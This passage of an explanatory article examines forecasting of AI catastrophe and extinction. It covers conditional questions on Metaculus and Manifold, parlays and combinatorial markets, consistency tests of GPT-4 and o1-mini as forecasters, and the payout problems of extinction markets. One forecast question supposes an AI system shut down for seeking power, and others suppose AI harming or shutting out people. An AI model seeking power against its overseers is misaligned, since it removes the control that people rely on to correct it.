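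Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament with a new conditional question each week, about 60 in all, ended in December 2024. The site still seems to offer conditional pairs, since a March 2026 copy of its help pages, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus resolution council*, has an entry on them.

### Four warning signs and extinction

In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues brought the best questions from their study of conditional trees to Metaculus. The series asks whether AI will reduce the population to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, then asks about four possible warning signs, and then pairs each sign with the main question. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* asks the same as a market, with these prices for the main event:

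| Warning sign | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe before 2050 with an insufficient response | 66% | 4% |
| Shutdown of an AI system for seeking power, before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary institutions, before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |

All eight prices concern the same event, so one overall probability has to fit all four rows. The row about shutdowns requires it to be at least 13% and the row about revenue at most 13%, so it must be 13%, apart from rounding. This is possible only if traders are certain that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will ever shut down an AI for seeking power. Hardly anyone believes that, but only two people had traded in the market, so the prices are weak evidence of what Manifold's users think.

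The 13% is also more than six times the 2% on Metaculus and about fifty times the superforecasters' average in the original study. Anyone who took one branch from Manifold and another from Metaculus would mostly be measuring this difference between the sites.

### How markets price combinations

Manifold's prices for the warning signs come from conditional bets. Suppose a share in "catastrophe, if AGI by 2030" costs *q*. It pays $1 if both happen, nothing if AGI arrives by 2030 without a catastrophe, and refunds *q* if AGI doesn't arrive by then. With A for AGI by 2030 and B for catastrophe, the share is fairly priced when

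*q* = P(A and B) + P(not A) × *q*,

which gives *q* = P(A and B) / P(A), the evidential P(B|A).

A combination bet, or parlay, pays only if every part of it happens, so its price estimates the joint probability. Parlays now make up much of the trading on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. Ramsey and Gouker (2026), in *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*, report that parlays accounted for 61% of nearly $5 billion in trading over one September weekend. For the third quarter, they accounted for about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion, according to Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*. The price of a parlay on AGI by 2030 and a catastrophe before 2100 would estimate the probability that both happen, which separate forecasts of the two events don't provide.

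The most complete design is a combinatorial market, which stores a probability for every possible world and calculates all other prices from those. In the version economist Robin Hanson proposed, an automated market maker accepts every trade. A trader who changes a world's probability from *p* to *p*′ earns an amount proportional to log(*p*′/*p*) if that world turns out to be real.

Suppose the market starts with the example expert's beliefs, including a 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI by 2030, and a trader thinks the 25% should be 40%. With a scale of $100, the trade works like this:

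| World | Before | After | Trader's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030, catastrophe | 15% | 24% | +$47 |
| AGI by 2030, no catastrophe | 45% | 36% | −$22 |
| No AGI by 2030, catastrophe | 5% | 5% | $0 |
| No AGI by 2030, no catastrophe | 35% | 35% | $0 |

The trader neither wins nor loses if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030, as with a conditional bet. But here the trade also immediately raises the overall price of catastrophe from 20% to 29%, while the price of AGI by 2030 stays at 60%. The prices are always consistent because they all come from the same table, but that table becomes unmanageably large when there are many events.

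Most AI questions have taken simpler forms. *Forecasting AGI*, which collected them in early 2025, found that Polymarket and Kalshi both asked whether OpenAI would announce AGI that year. Manifold had separate markets on whether AGI would arrive before each of several years, with probabilities of 47% for before 2028 and 57% for before 2029. Any arrival before 2028 is also before 2029, so subtracting the first probability from the second gives a valid forecast of 10% for arrival during 2028. None of these markets links AGI to takeoff or catastrophe. Among the AI questions described here, only the conditional ones on Metaculus and Manifold do.

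### What keeps separate answers consistent

In a market, traders can profit when prices break a bound. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 costs 60 cents, one on a fast takeoff costs 50 cents, and one on both happening costs only 6 cents, which is below the Fréchet floor of 10. A trader can buy the contract on both for 6 cents, a bet against early AGI for 40 and a bet against a fast takeoff for 50, spending 96 cents in total. If both events happen, the contract on both pays $1. If only one happens, the bet against the other pays $1, and if neither happens, both of those bets pay. The trader makes at least 4 cents in every case, and such trades push the prices back inside the bounds.

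Real price gaps between platforms can persist, though. When *Forecasting AGI* collected its prices, Polymarket gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025, and Kalshi gave 24%. If both sites settled the question the same way, betting on it at Kalshi and against it at Polymarket would have cost 97 cents for a guaranteed dollar, a return of about 3% before fees.

A poll has no such mechanism. In a comment on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a trader multiplied five Metaculus forecasts to show that a high risk this decade was plausible:

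| Forecast on Metaculus | Probability |
|---|---|
| Weak AGI by the beginning of 2027 | 50% |
| Superintelligence within three years of weak AGI | 48% |
| A bad transition to a world with superintelligence | 50% |
| An AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people | 75% |
| Extinction follows a 95% fall in population | 40% |

The product is 3.6%, but Metaculus users gave only 1.4% to extinction from any cause by 2100. The difference persisted because nobody could make money from it. As the trader partly acknowledges, the multiplied forecasts don't fit together exactly. The 75% assumes a catastrophe that has already killed at least 10% of people, and a bad transition might not kill that many. Superintelligence by 2030 also doesn't imply extinction by 2030. The Metaculus forecasts may therefore have been less contradictory than they looked, but users had no incentive on the site to check.

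A poll can enforce consistency within a single question. Metaculus, for example, has a multiple-choice format in which a forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%. A question covering both AGI by 2030 and catastrophe before 2100 would need only four options: both, only AGI, only catastrophe, and neither. Each forecaster would then give a probability for every combination, and all the marginal and conditional probabilities could be calculated from those four numbers.

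### Testing AI forecasters

Researchers can ask a language model the same question in ten forms, which would tire a person, and measure how often its forecasts contradict one another. For *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked two OpenAI models 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. The table shows how often each model's forecasts broke a consistency rule by a wide margin.

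| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For Bayes' rule, the models gave P(A), P(B), P(A|B) and P(B|A), which allow the joint probability to be calculated in two ways. A wide margin is a difference of more than four percentage points between the two results. GPT-4 was far better than the older model at the simple rules but only a little better at Bayes' rule, which matters most for joint beliefs. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut its failure rate on the first rule to 2.9%, but its failure rate on Bayes' rule rose to 68.6%.

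Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the tests to ten rules, including the Fréchet bounds. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model, and counted a failure when it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this often:

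| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on "A and B" | 24% | 23% |
| Bounds on "A or B" | 48% | 48% |
| P(A) × P(B\|A) equals P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Law of total probability | 47% | 45% |

The bounds on "A and B" are easier to satisfy than the product rule or the law of total probability, because they allow a range of answers instead of only one. A model can therefore stay within the bounds without having a coherent joint belief.

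Among the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that violated the product rule less also tended to forecast more accurately. The correlation between product-rule violations and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from the news. For the law of total probability, the corresponding correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. These results call for caution because a model can satisfy some rules by answering 50% to every question. Better models may also be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other.

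Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers until they were consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Checking consistency is therefore more useful for flagging possible problems in forecasts than for improving them.

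These models are very old, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of current models. The method is still useful for AI questions that won't resolve for decades, because it can find contradictions today. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks on questions about 2028 for this purpose.

### Payouts nobody can collect

Prediction markets give traders the wrong incentives on questions about extinction. Suppose a trader thinks extinction by 2030 is 30% likely, and a bet against it costs 90 cents and pays $1. By her own estimate the bet is worth only 70 cents, but if she loses it, she is dead and has no use for the money. If she survives, she makes 10 cents. She should therefore bet against extinction however likely she thinks it is, and if enough traders reason like this, the price of a bet on extinction falls towards zero.

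Questions about smaller catastrophes have the same problem. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans in* had a price of 5%. A reader can't use that as an upper limit on the chance of extinction by 2030 through a similarly sudden disaster, even though extinction would also kill more than 5% of people. A commenter, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, pointed out that AI would kill everyone in most such cases, and that the market covers the narrower case in which half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out.

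Distant deadlines can leave market prices too high or too low. Suppose the market on AI and the four warning signs used real money, and a trader knew that the correct price was 1% when the market price was 13%. A bet against the catastrophe would cost 87 cents and pay $1 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. A savings account pays more, so the wrong price could last for decades. Prices that break a bound could last for the same reason, because a guaranteed profit of 4 cents on 96 is attractive if the bets settle next month but not if they settle in 2100.

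Metaculus awards points for forecasts, and users have joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability, because nobody will be around to lose points if it happens. That reasoning is correct for a forecaster who cares only about her score. This incentive probably has little effect on questions about 2100, since few of today's forecasters expect to enjoy their points then, and even a slight wish to be accurate would outweigh such a remote reward. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes a more serious problem, which is that forecasters on these questions get almost no feedback to help them improve.

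One attempt to avoid these problems asks about later expert opinion instead of the catastrophe itself. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* will settle according to a poll in 2100, which asks what probability experts should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. Winners can collect on this bet if the person who promised to run the poll, or a successor, is still there to do it. But its price of 38% is a forecast of what experts will say if humanity survives, not a probability of catastrophe, and survival may well persuade them that the risk was never very high.

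Another difficulty with conditional pairs is that the branch readers most want to know about is often the one Metaculus is least likely to score. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave a 6% chance to an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response. If they are right, Metaculus would have only about a 6% chance of scoring forecasts of extinction after such a catastrophe. A more extreme example is Metaculus' pair on whether humans will go extinct by 2100, depending on whether OpenAI solves alignment before June 30, 2027. Forecasters who consider it nearly impossible that OpenAI will do so have almost no reason to think hard about what would follow if it did.

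Scores on other subjects also accumulate slowly. The roughly 60 pairs in the Conditional Cup produced at most 60 scored branches. If the less likely branch of each pair had a 10% chance, only about six of those scores would have been for forecasts that assumed the less likely outcome. In the extinction pairs, a branch may not be scored until 2100 even if its condition comes true by 2030.
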